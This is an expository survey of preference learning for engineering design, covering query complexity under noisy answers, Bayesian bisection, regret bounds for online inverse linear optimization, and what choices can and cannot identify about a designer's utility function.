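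Learning the weights can be impossible when the system does not choose the questions. Ge and colleagues prove this with a source that supplies only pairs in which one design is better on every objective. Any designer with non-negative weights prefers the better design, so someone who cares only about cost and someone who cares only about mass always give identical answers. The system's estimate must therefore be far from the true weights of at least one of them.

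The same pairs can reveal the weights if the designer makes logistic errors, because her error rate then depends on her weights. E beats F by 0.1 on cost, mass and strength and ties with it on durability, so the difference in utility is $0.1(1 - w_4)$. With $\beta = 20$, a designer whose durability weight is 0.1 will wrongly choose F 14% of the time, and one whose durability weight is 0.5 will do so 27% of the time. A system could tell the two designers apart by counting their mistakes, but it would need about a hundred answers to do so with 95% confidence.

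I would not expect this to work on an engineer, because she can see that E is at least as good as F on every count and will choose E every time unless she selects F by accident. The information comes entirely from the assumption about how people err.

The gap between active and passive learning is just as wide for ranking. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) consider $n$ objects with known positions in $d$-dimensional space, which a person ranks by distance from an ideal point that the system doesn't know. This model includes weighted sums as a special case. Of the $n!$ ways to order the objects, only about $n^{2d}/(2^d d!)$ are possible for some ideal point. With 100 designs and four dimensions, identifying one of these possible rankings takes about 45 bits, compared with about 525 if any order were allowed.

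Their algorithm takes the objects in random order and compares each with those already ranked. If earlier answers already imply the result of a comparison, it fills that in without asking. Each question corresponds to a plane, and the answers together confine the ideal point to a cell. The algorithm needs to ask a question only if its plane crosses that cell, and fewer planes do as the cell shrinks. On average, it asks a constant multiple of $d \log n$ questions.

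If the pairs are random instead, the system needs nearly all of them. The cell has at least $d$ sides, each belonging to a particular pair, and the ranking stays ambiguous until all those pairs have appeared. For 100 designs in four dimensions, an even chance of a complete ranking requires at least 4,160 of the 4,950 pairs.

Jamieson and Nowak's result is an average over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of objects contain a cell with $n - 1$ sides, and a person whose ideal point lies in that cell may have to answer $n - 1$ questions. A designer can't know beforehand whether her ideal point lies in such a cell, but such cases are rare.

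The reduction in queries depends on the weights linking the designs to each other. In *multinomial logit* models, the logistic model for picks from a set, each item can have its own utility, unrelated to the others. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) shows that learning $n$ such utilities to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $n \log n$ queries if the system chooses them as it goes, and at least on the order of $n^2 \log n$ if it fixes them in advance. Active learning still needs fewer answers, but the number grows faster than the number of designs instead of with its logarithm. The lower bounds hold even if each query is a pick from a larger set.

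### Constant errors

If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, it provides at most 0.278 bits, and the minimum number of answers needed to identify four weights in steps of 0.05 rises from 11 to $10.8/0.278$, or about 39. If the system accepts a 5% chance of identifying the wrong weights, the minimum is 36.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. To have a 95% chance of getting all 15 of the earlier questions right, the system can get each one wrong at most 0.34% of the time. At an error rate of 20%, the majority of 15 answers is wrong 0.42% of the time, and the majority of 17 is wrong 0.26% of the time. The system therefore asks each question 17 times, for a total of $15 \times 17 = 255$ questions, more than six times the floor.

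Some of that excess comes from using 15 questions when 11 would do, but most comes from repeating each question. The system can learn at most one bit in total from the replies to a yes-or-no question, however often it asks, so 17 replies give less than 0.06 bits each on average. After the first few replies agree, the system could predict the next one.

The system can save many questions by stopping early. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, describe a procedure that updates the probability of each answer after every reply and stops when one is likely enough. At an error rate of 20%, each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by four, so the procedure stops when one answer leads by a fixed number of replies. A lead of four gives odds of 256 to 1 and takes 6.6 replies on average.

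*Bayesian bisection* keeps a probability for every possible value of the weight. It asks about the median (the value with half the probability on each side), updates the probabilities, and moves on without settling the question. If 20% of answers are wrong, it multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favors by 1.6 and those on the other side by 0.4. For example, suppose all cost weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first, and the designer's true weight is 0.4.

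1. The system asks about 0.5, and she says her weight is lower. Values below 0.5 now have 80% of the probability, and the median moves to 0.31.
2. It asks about 0.31, and she says higher. The median moves to 0.43.
3. It asks about 0.43, and she says lower. The median moves to 0.36.

After three answers, the system still gives a 13% probability to values above 0.5. If the first answer had been a mistake, later answers would gradually move the median back up. Plain halving would have ruled those values out permanently. Since each question splits the probability evenly, each answer provides the full 0.278 bits of information.

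The rule comes from communication engineering. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) attributes it to Horstein, who imagined a sender conveying a number over an unreliable line while seeing what arrived at the other end. The sender always transmits whether the number is above or below the receiver's current median. Later work proved that no other rule reduces the receiver's remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, more than this one.

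Gu and Xu quote a bound for a version of this method by Burnashev and Zigangirov. To find one of $n$ positions on a line with error rate $p$ and failure probability $\delta$, it needs on average at most

$$\frac{\log_2 n + \log_2(1/\delta) + \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}{1 - h(p)}$$

answers. Since the 1,771 combinations can be put in a line, the bound applies to them and comes to 62. The table compares the methods at an error rate of 20%, aiming for 95% confidence.

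| Method | Answers |
|---|---|
| 15 questions, one weight at a time, 17 answers each | 255 |
| 11 questions that halve the line, 15 answers each | 165 |
| The same 11, each until one answer leads by four | 73 on average |
| Bayesian bisection | at most 62 on average |
| Floor | 36 |

Early stopping gets most of the benefit, and bisection adds little to it at this size. Repetition needs more samples as the number of positions $n$ grows, because a longer search has more questions to get right and each answer must be more certain. The extra factor is of order $\log \log n$, which hardly grows at all. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) report that two earlier algorithms that avoid this factor do worse than plain repetition until $n$ exceeds roughly $10^{10^{11}}$. Their own algorithm, based on bisection, beat repetition in their simulations from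 1,000 positions upward and used 2.3 times fewer samples at a billion. One weight in steps of 0.05 has only 21 positions, well below that range.

A more serious problem with repeating questions is that the calculations assume each reply is a fresh attempt, but an engineer who sees the same two arms 17 times will remember what she said. Jamieson and Nowak call errors persistent if asking again always brings the same reply. They show that a system can still find an approximately correct ranking despite such errors, using on the order of $d \log^2 n$ comparisons. Bisection is also partly protected because its questions keep changing, but an engineer who misjudges one pair will often misjudge a similar one in the same way.

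### Errors that rise near ties

Under the logistic model, errors become more frequent as the questions get closer to the true weight. With $\beta = 20$, the five questions about the suspension-arm designer's cost weight have error rates of 12%, 5%, 38%, 32% and 47%, so she would answer all five correctly less than one time in five. The system can exaggerate the differences between the two designs until one score differs by the whole scale, but that only lowers the last error rate to 45%.

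Repeating the last question until the answer was clear would be a waste. Her weight is 0.4 and the question is whether it is above 0.406, so a wrong answer hardly matters. Ge and colleagues use this fact in their algorithm for noisy answers, which asks each question a fixed number of times. If there is a clear majority, the algorithm halves the range as before. If the vote is close to even, it concludes that the weight is near the value it asked about and stops.

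The number of repetitions that guarantees success is of order $1/(p_0 - \tfrac12)^2$, where $p_0 = F(\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1})$ is the chance of a correct answer when the utilities differ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. For four objectives, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 20$, $p_0$ is 0.64, and Gretta and Price's formula gives about 1,150 repetitions of each question. A real system would need far fewer than this worst-case figure, but the number would still grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because $F$ is almost a straight line near zero and $p_0 - \tfrac12$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Gretta and Price cite a proof that any search with errors of this kind has the same growth.

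Ge and colleagues conclude that their active algorithm needs far fewer answers than passive learning even under logistic errors. I don't think their formulas show this. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result to a wider class of error models, showing that a system that fits the weights to $n$ passively received answers gets within a distance of order $\sqrt{(m + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, provided that the pairs differ in every direction. Solving for $n$ again gives a number of answers that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

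Choosing the questions still helps, but by a constant factor. For a designer with two objectives, how much one answer says about $w$ is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,g^2,$$

where $p$ is the chance of an error and $g$ is how fast the difference in utility changes as $w$ changes. Suppose her weight is 0.5 and $\beta = 20$. If the system keeps asking about (0, 1) and (1, 0), it can fix $w$ to within 0.016 with 95% confidence after about 40 answers. With random pairs from the five-design front of the previous section, it takes about 245. To be twice as precise, the two systems need about 160 and 980. Without errors, the active system would have needed one more answer.

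Near-ties are useful when each option has a large advantage and the two cancel at the designer's weights. She is torn between (0, 1) and (1, 0) for this reason, and a small change in $w$ would tip the balance, so $g$ is 2. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when she is torn, but that doesn't help much if $g$ is small. For (0.69, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.69), $g$ is 0.04, and an answer gives 1/2,500 as much information about $w$. The previous section's warning against near-ties applies to pairs like these.

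Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend near-ties for a related reason. They start from a fixed collection of pairs, such as alternative replies from a chatbot, and want the system to learn which member of each pair people prefer. Standard methods select the pair whose utility difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that a difference can be very uncertain but clearly positive, in which case the preferred member is already known. Their method selects pairs for which zero is still a plausible difference. The number of answers it needs depends on the collection and grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference in it. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for logistic errors.

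Near-ties still take many questions to resolve when the designer picks from a larger set. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on how many picks it takes to rank several items without other feedback. The bound is proportional to $1/(P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of choosing the item she is least likely to pick. If she picks each of two designs once in a thousand times, the system needs thousands of picks to determine which one she prefers.

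### Asking people

Zilberstein and colleagues tested several of these methods in simulation, with six objectives and up to 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target precision. When the simulated users made no errors, the algorithm of Ge and colleagues was among the best. When they misjudged differences in utility by up to a fixed amount, its accuracy fell more than any other method's. The version tested seems to have been the one that assumes error-free answers, in which one wrong answer about the first weight permanently excludes the true value. Zilberstein and colleagues built a hybrid that begins by cutting through the middle of the set of possible weights and finishes with a slower procedure that is guaranteed to converge. It needed nearly as few questions and had 30% less error when the answers were noisy.

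They then tried the hybrid on 26 people from academic communities, who compared possible results of a US heart transplant policy. Each option listed six outcomes, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts have to travel. People could also answer that a pair was too close to call. Fixing the six weights to within 0.05 took an average of 39.8 answers, with a range of 17 to 74. The simplest count of the possible sets of six weights, in steps of 0.05, gives a minimum of 16 answers.

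The system stops when few sets of weights remain consistent with the answers, even if some answers were wrong. To test the learned weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each person ten more random questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the replies, or 80% leaving out pairs that people had found too close to call. Most of the remaining misses were near-ties, since the figure rose to 93.6% when the researchers did not count disagreements over pairs whose predicted utilities differed by 0.1 or less. If every answer had instead had the same 20% chance of being wrong, 40 answers would have carried at most 11 bits, less than the 15.7 needed to specify six weights in steps of 0.05.

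The average of 40 also covers only the people who finished. The study left out those who gave up, who stopped after 8.3 questions on average.

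## Learning from picks the system only observes

An engineer who gives up on a questionnaire after eight questions still picks designs every week as part of her job. A system can learn from those picks without asking her anything, but it can't choose which designs she compares. Finding the weights in her utility function this way can require far more data than asking well-chosen questions, and some kinds of pairs never reveal them. Recommending designs she will like is easier. In the second half of 2026, researchers worked out almost exactly how much utility she must lose to the system's mistakes while it learns.

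### Watching and recommending

The problem is *online inverse linear optimization*. Ordinary optimization starts from the weights and finds the best design, whereas inverse optimization works back from the best design to the weights. "Online" means that the picks arrive one at a time. In the form that Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, give it, every round $t$ has three steps:

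1. A set of designs $X_t$ appears.
2. The system recommends one of them, $\hat{x}_t$.
3. The designer picks the one she likes best, $x_t$, and the system sees her pick.

The system never observes a utility or how much worse its recommendation was than the designer's pick. The guarantees in this section hold even if an opponent who has watched every earlier round chooses each set of options to mislead the system.

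*Regret* is the total utility she would have lost by following the recommendations. If her weights are $w$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot (x_t - \hat{x}_t).$$

Suppose the system first guesses that the suspension-arm designer weighs all four objectives equally. It recommends B, the tough one, from the five arms on the front, but she picks E. Under her true weights, E is worth 0.62 and B 0.57, so the round adds 0.05 to the regret. If the same five arms came back every week, the system could recommend E from then on and add no more regret.

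### One unknown weight

With two objectives, the system only has to learn the weight $w$ on the first. Suppose it has already learned from a pick on the five-design front that $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the next set contains (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the two designs tie at $w = 0.5$, so her pick halves the interval. If the set contains (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.9), the second design has the higher utility for every $w$ above 1/3, which includes every weight still possible. The system then learns nothing from her pick, but it also loses nothing, because it recommended that design.

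The system always learns something from a wrong recommendation. Suppose its estimate is 0.5, the designer's true weight is 0.42, and the set contains (0.75, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.7), which have equal utility at $w = 0.45$. The system recommends (0.75, 0.25), but she picks (0.2, 0.7), so the regret is 0.03. Her pick shows that $w$ is below 0.45, which shrinks the interval for $w$ to a quarter of its length.

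The system can recommend the wrong design only if the tie lies between its estimate and her true weight. Her pick then rules out the estimate and everything on the far side of it. If the estimate is always the middle of the interval, each mistake removes at least half of the interval. The utility lost is at most twice the distance from the tie to her weight, because the difference in utility between two designs changes by at most 2 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1. With an interval of length 0.2, the first mistake can lose at most 0.2 in utility, the second 0.1, the third 0.05 and so on, so the total loss stays below 0.4 however many sets she picks from.

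### Cutting planes

With more objectives, the same reasoning uses planes. Let $\hat{w}$ be the system's estimate and $\delta = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ the difference between her pick and the recommendation. Her pick is at least as good as the recommendation by her own weights, so $w \cdot \delta \ge 0$. The recommendation was the best option by the estimate, so $\hat{w} \cdot \delta \le 0$. The plane through the origin at right angles to $\delta$ therefore separates her weights from the estimate, though either may lie on the plane itself. A *cutting-plane method* keeps the region of weights that fit all her picks, uses a central point of that region as the estimate, and after each mistake cuts away the side that contains the estimate.

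Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

$$w \cdot \delta \;\le\; (w - \hat{w}) \cdot \delta,$$

so a mistake is expensive only if the estimate is far from her weights in the direction of $\delta$. In one dimension, halving the interval halves that distance. With more dimensions, the cuts can leave a long, thin region, as they can in the polyhedral method, and a mistake along its length still costs a lot.

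The usual remedy is to pad the region by a margin of about $1/T$ on every side. The padded region always contains a ball around her weights with volume proportional to $1/T^d$, where $d$ is the number of objectives. Each mistake made while the region is wider than the margin in the direction of the cut removes a fixed share of the padded volume, so there can be only on the order of $d \log T$ such mistakes. Each remaining mistake adds about $1/T$ to the regret, for a total of about 1 across all $T$ rounds. Gollapudi and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2021 to show that total regret need grow only as $d \log T$.

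Their method is slow because every round can add a face to the region. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimate that one recommendation takes at least on the order of $d^5T^3$ operations, or about a trillion for $d = 4$ objectives and $T = 1{,}000$ rounds.

### From √T to √d

In 2017, Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider proved the first regret bound, which grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel reduced this to $d^4 \log T$ in 2021. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to $d \log T$ the same year. They also proved a bound that does not depend on $T$, but it grows roughly as $d^d$, which is 256 for four objectives and ten billion for ten. Sakaue and colleagues then achieved $d \log T$ with a method whose computation per round does not grow with $T$.

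In August, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removed the logarithm and proved a bound of order $d$ for any number of rounds, but its method takes time exponential in $d$. In September, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved a bound of the same order with a fast method. Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the bound to order $\sqrt{d}$ but did not prove that the computation is feasible. In October, Gupta and colleagues achieved the $\sqrt{d}$ bound with a method that runs in polynomial time.

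The table shows how these bounds grow for four objectives. It omits constant factors, so only the growth along each row is meaningful.

| Year or month | Order of the bound | 100 picks | 10,000 picks | 1,000,000 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $\sqrt{T}$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2021 | $d \ln T$ | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| August 2026 | $d$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| September 2026 | $\sqrt{d}$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The methods of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues keep no region at all. They hold one estimate and nudge it toward her pick after each mistake. E is better than B by 0.2 on cost and on mass, and worse by 0.3 on strength and on durability. A system that adds half of each difference to its equal weights gets 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, and these rank E first. (They no longer add up to one, but only their ratios affect the ranking.)

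The difficulty is choosing how far to move. The method of Cai and colleagues records the directions in which it has already learned a lot and takes shorter steps along them. In the older methods, the squared step lengths shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit as a logarithm, which produces the $\log T$. Cai and colleagues strengthen the record so that the squared lengths shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, whose sum is finite.

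An even stronger record would reduce the regret further but shorten the steps so quickly that the estimate could stop before it reached her weights. Gupta and colleagues use the stronger record and erase each entry once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the system made that entry. This change reduces the bound from order $d$ to order $\sqrt{d}$.

No method can guarantee a total loss below $\sqrt{d}$. The proof uses a designer who cares equally about all $d$ objectives, with a coin flip for each one deciding whether she wants more or less of it. In round $i$, an opponent offers two designs that are opposites on objective $i$ and equal on everything else. Earlier rounds don't help the system guess which she prefers, so it is wrong half the time and loses $\sqrt{d}$ on average over $d$ rounds.

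An engineer with non-negative weights is easier to learn from because she always wants more of each objective, so her choice is trivial to predict when one design is better on every objective. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a regret bound of order $\log(d+1)$ for non-negative weights that sum to one.

These papers are all recent, from the second half of 2026, and AI systems did much of the mathematics. Cai et al. and Gupta et al. report that systems built on Google's Gemini models found their main proofs, which the human authors then checked. Gupta et al. also verified their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

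### What a finite total is worth

If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ or $d \log T$, the designer's average loss per round shrinks toward zero, but the total loss grows without limit. With a bound that does not depend on $T$, the total loss from the system's mistakes stays finite however many rounds it observes. Cai and colleagues describe such mistakes as "not merely rare but exhausted".

The system can go on making mistakes forever and still have a bounded total loss, if the losses shrink fast enough. An opponent can keep offering designs that would tie at weights closer and closer to the designer's true weight, so that each mistake loses less. A system that loses 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on never loses more than 0.2 in total. Sakaue notes that his September theorem does not guarantee a finite number of wrong recommendations.

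Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves that guarantee under stronger assumptions. Each set must have a single best design, and there must be some weights, not necessarily the designer's, under which her pick always beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. Integer problems meet the margin condition automatically. His methods update the estimate only after a wrong recommendation, so their bounds depend on the number of mistakes instead of the number of rounds.

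Whole-number scores help because they limit the weights at which two designs can tie. With two objectives and every score a whole number of tenths, as in the table of suspension arms, ties can occur at only 63 weights between 0 and 1, which divide the range into 64 pieces. A system that always guesses the middle one of the remaining pieces halves their number with each mistake, so it makes at most six mistakes, unless the designer's weight is exactly at a tie.

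The constants matter a great deal in practice. Sakaue's September bound is $2^{21}\sqrt{d}$, which is about 4.2 million for the suspension arm's four objectives. (The theorem requires designs to lie within a distance of 1 from a common center, which holds for four scores between 0 and 1.) The designer loses at most 1 from a single bad recommendation, so for the first four million picks the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss. It establishes the correct order of growth but has no other practical use.

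The October method of Gupta and colleagues limits total loss to $12.75\sqrt{d}$, or 25.5 for four objectives. If every recommendation could lose a full point, this bound would be below the worst case from the 26th pick onward. But by the designer's weights, the worst suspension arm on the front is only 0.06 below the best, so a system that always recommended it would need 425 picks to lose 25.5, and few engineers choose that many. The bound assumes an opponent who tries to maximize the loss, so a system that observes picks in an ordinary design office may do much better.

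### Designers who pick wrongly

The basic theory assumes that the designer always picks the best design according to her weights. Cai and colleagues show that their method only requires her pick to be at least as good as the system's recommendation. The guarantee still holds if she overlooks the best design but picks a better one than the system recommended.

Picks worse than the recommendation do increase regret. If such picks fall short by a total of $C$, Cai and colleagues obtain regret of order $d + C$, but the system must know an upper limit on $C$ in advance. Regret stays finite because the steps the system takes in updating its estimate add up to a finite distance. If bad picks use up too much of that distance in the wrong direction, the estimate can never recover, and the system may keep losing utility even though every later pick is correct. Erasing old entries from the record avoids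 this problem. Gupta and colleagues report regret of order $\sqrt{d} + C$ without knowing $C$, although they only sketch the argument in their conclusion.

In some problems the system can detect that the designer's picks contradict each other. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies sets with an exchange property, such as all the ways to choose three optional features out of six. If she picks correctly, each feature she chooses is worth at least as much to her as each one she leaves out. The system draws an arrow from every chosen feature to every rejected one. If the arrows form a loop, at least one pick was wrong, and the system starts again. With up to $C$ wrong picks, its regret is of order $(C+1)\,d \log d$.

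All these bounds grow with the number or size of the errors, so they keep growing for a person who errs at a steady rate. Suppose she picks wrongly one time in ten and loses 0.02 in utility each time. After a million picks she has lost 2,000. Sakaue's November bound limits how far the system can fall behind her actual picks, errors included. The limit is a constant plus a term that grows with the square root of her total loss, and the square root of 2,000 is about 45. The possible shortfall per pick therefore shrinks as she makes more picks, but the bound does not guarantee that the system will ever do better than she does.

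It might, if her errors are random. Sakaue also treats a related problem in which the system guesses a number, such as the value of one arm to her, and she replies only that the guess is too high or too low. If each reply is wrong with a fixed probability $p$ below one half, the total error of the guesses is finite, of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

The bound is 1.6 times as large as with perfect replies at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Under a random utility model, the error rate approaches one half as the two options get closer in utility, so no fixed $p$ below one half bounds it for all her replies and the result does not apply.

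A designer whose utility is not a weighted sum causes a similar problem without making any mistakes. If she prefers (0.45, 0.45) to (1, 0) and (0, 1), her pick falls short by at least 0.05 under any weights. Each time she picks from that set, the total error in the theory grows by at least 0.05, which weakens the guarantee. Priorities that drift over the years have the same effect.

### Good recommendations without the weights

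A system can have low regret without learning the designer's weights precisely. Suppose the system has narrowed her weight on the first of two objectives to between 0.4 and 0.6, and in every set that comes up, any two designs have equal utility only at a weight below 0.4 or above 0.6. The same design is then best for every weight in the range, so the system always recommends correctly, but even a thousand picks don't narrow the range.

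Cai and colleagues point out that no amount of data can separate two sets of weights that lead to the same choices. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on how far their method's estimate can be from the designer's true weights, but that limit is 1.46 times as large at the end as at the start. The estimate could therefore end up farther from her weights than it began, even though the total loss from its mistakes stays small.

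The gap matters when the designs change. If a new alloy produces two arms that tie at 0.5, a system that has been right a thousand times may get that choice wrong. The mistake counts toward the same finite total, so the designer still has a guarantee, but it doesn't extend to someone who wants to infer her priorities from the system's estimate.

Some methods do not produce an estimate of the weights. A *proper* learner, such as those of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, chooses one set of weights before it sees the designs, then recommends the best design by those weights. Dewasurendra's method pools the votes of a very large number of tests, each of which accepts or rejects a design, and recommends the design with the most support, which may not be the best one under any set of weights. Sakaue's September method picks at random from a list of designs, with probabilities computed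 from comparisons between them.

At the other extreme, a single best choice fixes the direction of the weights if the available designs form a smooth curved surface, as Oki and Sakaue point out. Suppose the front is a quarter circle, with every design satisfying $y_1^2 + y_2^2 = 1$. The best design for a weight of $w$ has scores in the ratio $w$ to $1 - w$. If she picks (0.8, 0.6), then $w = 0.8/1.4$, or about 0.57. Her pick gives a single value of $w$ instead of the interval that a pick from five designs gave, provided that she can tell (0.8, 0.6) from (0.79, 0.61).

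## What unlimited choices leave undetermined

A designer who picks (0.8, 0.6) from a smooth curved front reveals an exact weight only if her utility is a weighted sum. Otherwise, the pick shows just that she likes this design at least as much as the others on the curve. Even from unlimited choices, what a system can learn depends on the form it assumes for her utility function, which designs she sees, and how it accounts for her mistakes. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions.

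### Five assumptions about utility

The table lists how many numbers a system has to learn under each of five assumptions about the designer's utility. The counts assume that she makes no errors and that the designs she compares cover every combination of scores.

| Assumed form | Free numbers, 4 objectives | Free numbers, 10 objectives | What her choices leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 | 9 | The scale |
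| Separate curves, four straight pieces each | 15 | 39 | The scale and the zero point |
| Pairwise interactions | 9 | 54 | The scale |
| Full Choquet integral | 14 | 1,022 | The scale |
| Any continuous utility | No limit | No limit | Any increasing transformation |

If a designer's utility function is a weighted sum, only the ratios between the weights affect her choices. About 15 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate those ratios if she makes no errors.

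If the system uses a separate curve for each objective, as Reverdy and colleagues do, and each curve consists of four straight pieces, it has to learn how much utility each piece adds. Four objectives require 16 of these amounts, and setting their total to 1 leaves 15 free numbers.

Choices reveal the shape of a curve because the designer can use one objective to measure another. Suppose she would accept a fall in strength from 0.6 to 0.5 only if the low-cost score rose from 0 to at least 0.25. If the low-cost score is already 0.25, it has to rise to 0.75 to make up for the same loss. The cost curve therefore rises as much between 0 and 0.25 as between 0.25 and 0.75. If she cares about only one objective, she has nothing to measure it against, and her choices show only that she wants more of it.

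Neither of these forms lets the value of one objective depend on another. An engineer may see little use in an arm that is cheap and light but scores poorly on every other objective, and a *Choquet integral* can represent this preference. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) use it to value uncertain prospects, which have a payoff for each possible state of the world. The same formula works for designs, with a score for each objective in place of a payoff for each state.

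It starts from a value $\nu$ for every group of objectives, which is the utility of a design that scores 1 on that group and 0 on everything else. To rate arm A, the system starts with its lowest score. All four scores reach 0.3, three of them also reach 0.4, two reach 0.6, and the low-cost score alone reaches 0.8. The utility is

$$u(A) = 0.3 + 0.1\,\nu(\text{cost, mass, strength}) + 0.2\,\nu(\text{cost, mass}) + 0.2\,\nu(\text{cost}).$$

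If the value of each group of objectives is the sum of the suspension-arm designer's weights for them, arm A scores 0.61, as before. If she values cost and mass together at 0.45 instead of 0.7, A's score drops to 0.56. Arm B's score stays at 0.57 because its formula doesn't include that group. She now prefers B, even though the value of each objective on its own is unchanged.

Four objectives form 16 groups. The empty group is worth 0 and the full group 1, which leaves 14 values to learn. The system could find each one by asking the designer to compare an arm that scores 1 on the group's objectives and 0 on the rest with arms that have the same score on all four. The group's value is the uniform score at which she has no preference. With ten objectives, the system would need 1,022 such searches.

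A common compromise keeps only the interactions between pairs:

$$u(y) = \sum_i a_i\,y_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\min(y_i, y_j).$$

A positive $a_{ij}$ rewards designs that do well on both objectives, and a negative one means that doing well on either is nearly enough. Four objectives require four single coefficients and six pair coefficients, which leaves nine free if all ten must sum to 1. With two objectives, coefficients of 0.3 for each objective and 0.4 for the pair give the middle design (0.45, 0.45) a utility of 0.45 and the extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1) a utility of 0.3, so a designer who picks the middle design no longer seems to be making a mistake.

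These forms depend more on the scales than a weighted sum does. Adding a $100 arm to the candidates changed the designer's weights, but her utility was still a weighted sum. A Choquet integral compares scores across objectives, so preferences that fit one may no longer fit any after the cost scale is stretched.

### Order without strength

If the system assumes only that the designer's utility is continuous, unlimited error-free choices give it a complete ranking of the designs and nothing more. Squaring every utility, or taking its square root, does not change the ranking. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, therefore count two utility functions as equivalent if one is an increasing transformation of the other.

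One designer's utility might be the product of the low-cost and strength scores, and another's the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the two designers always choose alike. If strength stays at 0.5, raising the low-cost score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.05 to the product, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. In the sum of logarithms, the first improvement adds almost six times as much as the second. A system that assumes utility is a sum of separate curves, one for each score, will settle on the logarithms, because the product is not such a sum. Both designers would give the same answers, so only this assumption determines whether the first improvement counts for more.

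The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose three arms have utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a new casting process produces the best arm half the time and the worst arm the other half. The process is worth 0.55 on average, so a designer who maximizes expected utility prefers it to the middle arm. If her utilities are instead the square roots of these (0.45, 0.71 and 0.95), the process is worth 0.70 on average, and she should take the middle arm. Her choices between finished arms can't show which set of utilities is hers.

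A system can fill the gap with a convention. *Recovering utility* (2023) defines the utility of an option $x$ as the number $u(x)$ for which $x$ is as good as an option that scores $u(x)$ on every objective. The suspension-arm designer's weights make E as good as an arm that scores 0.62 on all four objectives, so E's utility is 0.62. The convention gives each arm the same utility for everybody who ranks the arms as she does, but it does not determine how she would gamble.

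To learn how strong the designer's preferences are, the system needs another kind of answer, such as whether she prefers E to A more strongly than she prefers D to C. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, ranking comparisons by strength of preference is enough, under reasonable assumptions, to determine utility up to a linear transformation.

### From unlimited to finite data

No system has unlimited answers, and even a great many can leave the ranking undetermined. Chambers and colleagues describe a person who chooses among numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. An experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1 and eventually covers every such pair. If she had all the answers, continuity would imply that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits all of them and ranks 0 above 1. Its utility can change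 sharply between 0 and the smallest fraction she has asked about.

They prove a more drastic result for preferences over several objectives. Whatever the person prefers, the experimenter can keep choosing continuous preferences that fit every answer so far but approach complete indifference among all options. Unlimited data would identify the ranking, yet estimates from a finite but growing set of answers need not approach it.

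The remedy is to assume that higher scores are better. If the designer prefers E to A, she must then prefer any arm that scores at least as high as E on every score to any arm that scores no higher than A on any score. Each answer therefore settles a whole region of other comparisons, which keeps the estimates from swinging. Under this assumption, Chambers and colleagues prove that every ranking consistent with the answers converges to the true one as the questions fill in the range of possible designs. This holds even if the system allows that she may have been indifferent whenever she chose.

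*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, *local strictness*. This requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, some options very close to them are strictly ranked the same way. It excludes complete indifference, because someone indifferent to everything could have given any answers. The paper also allows errors, provided that the designer is always more likely than not to choose the better option. The system then selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest observed choices, which does not require knowing how often or where she errs.

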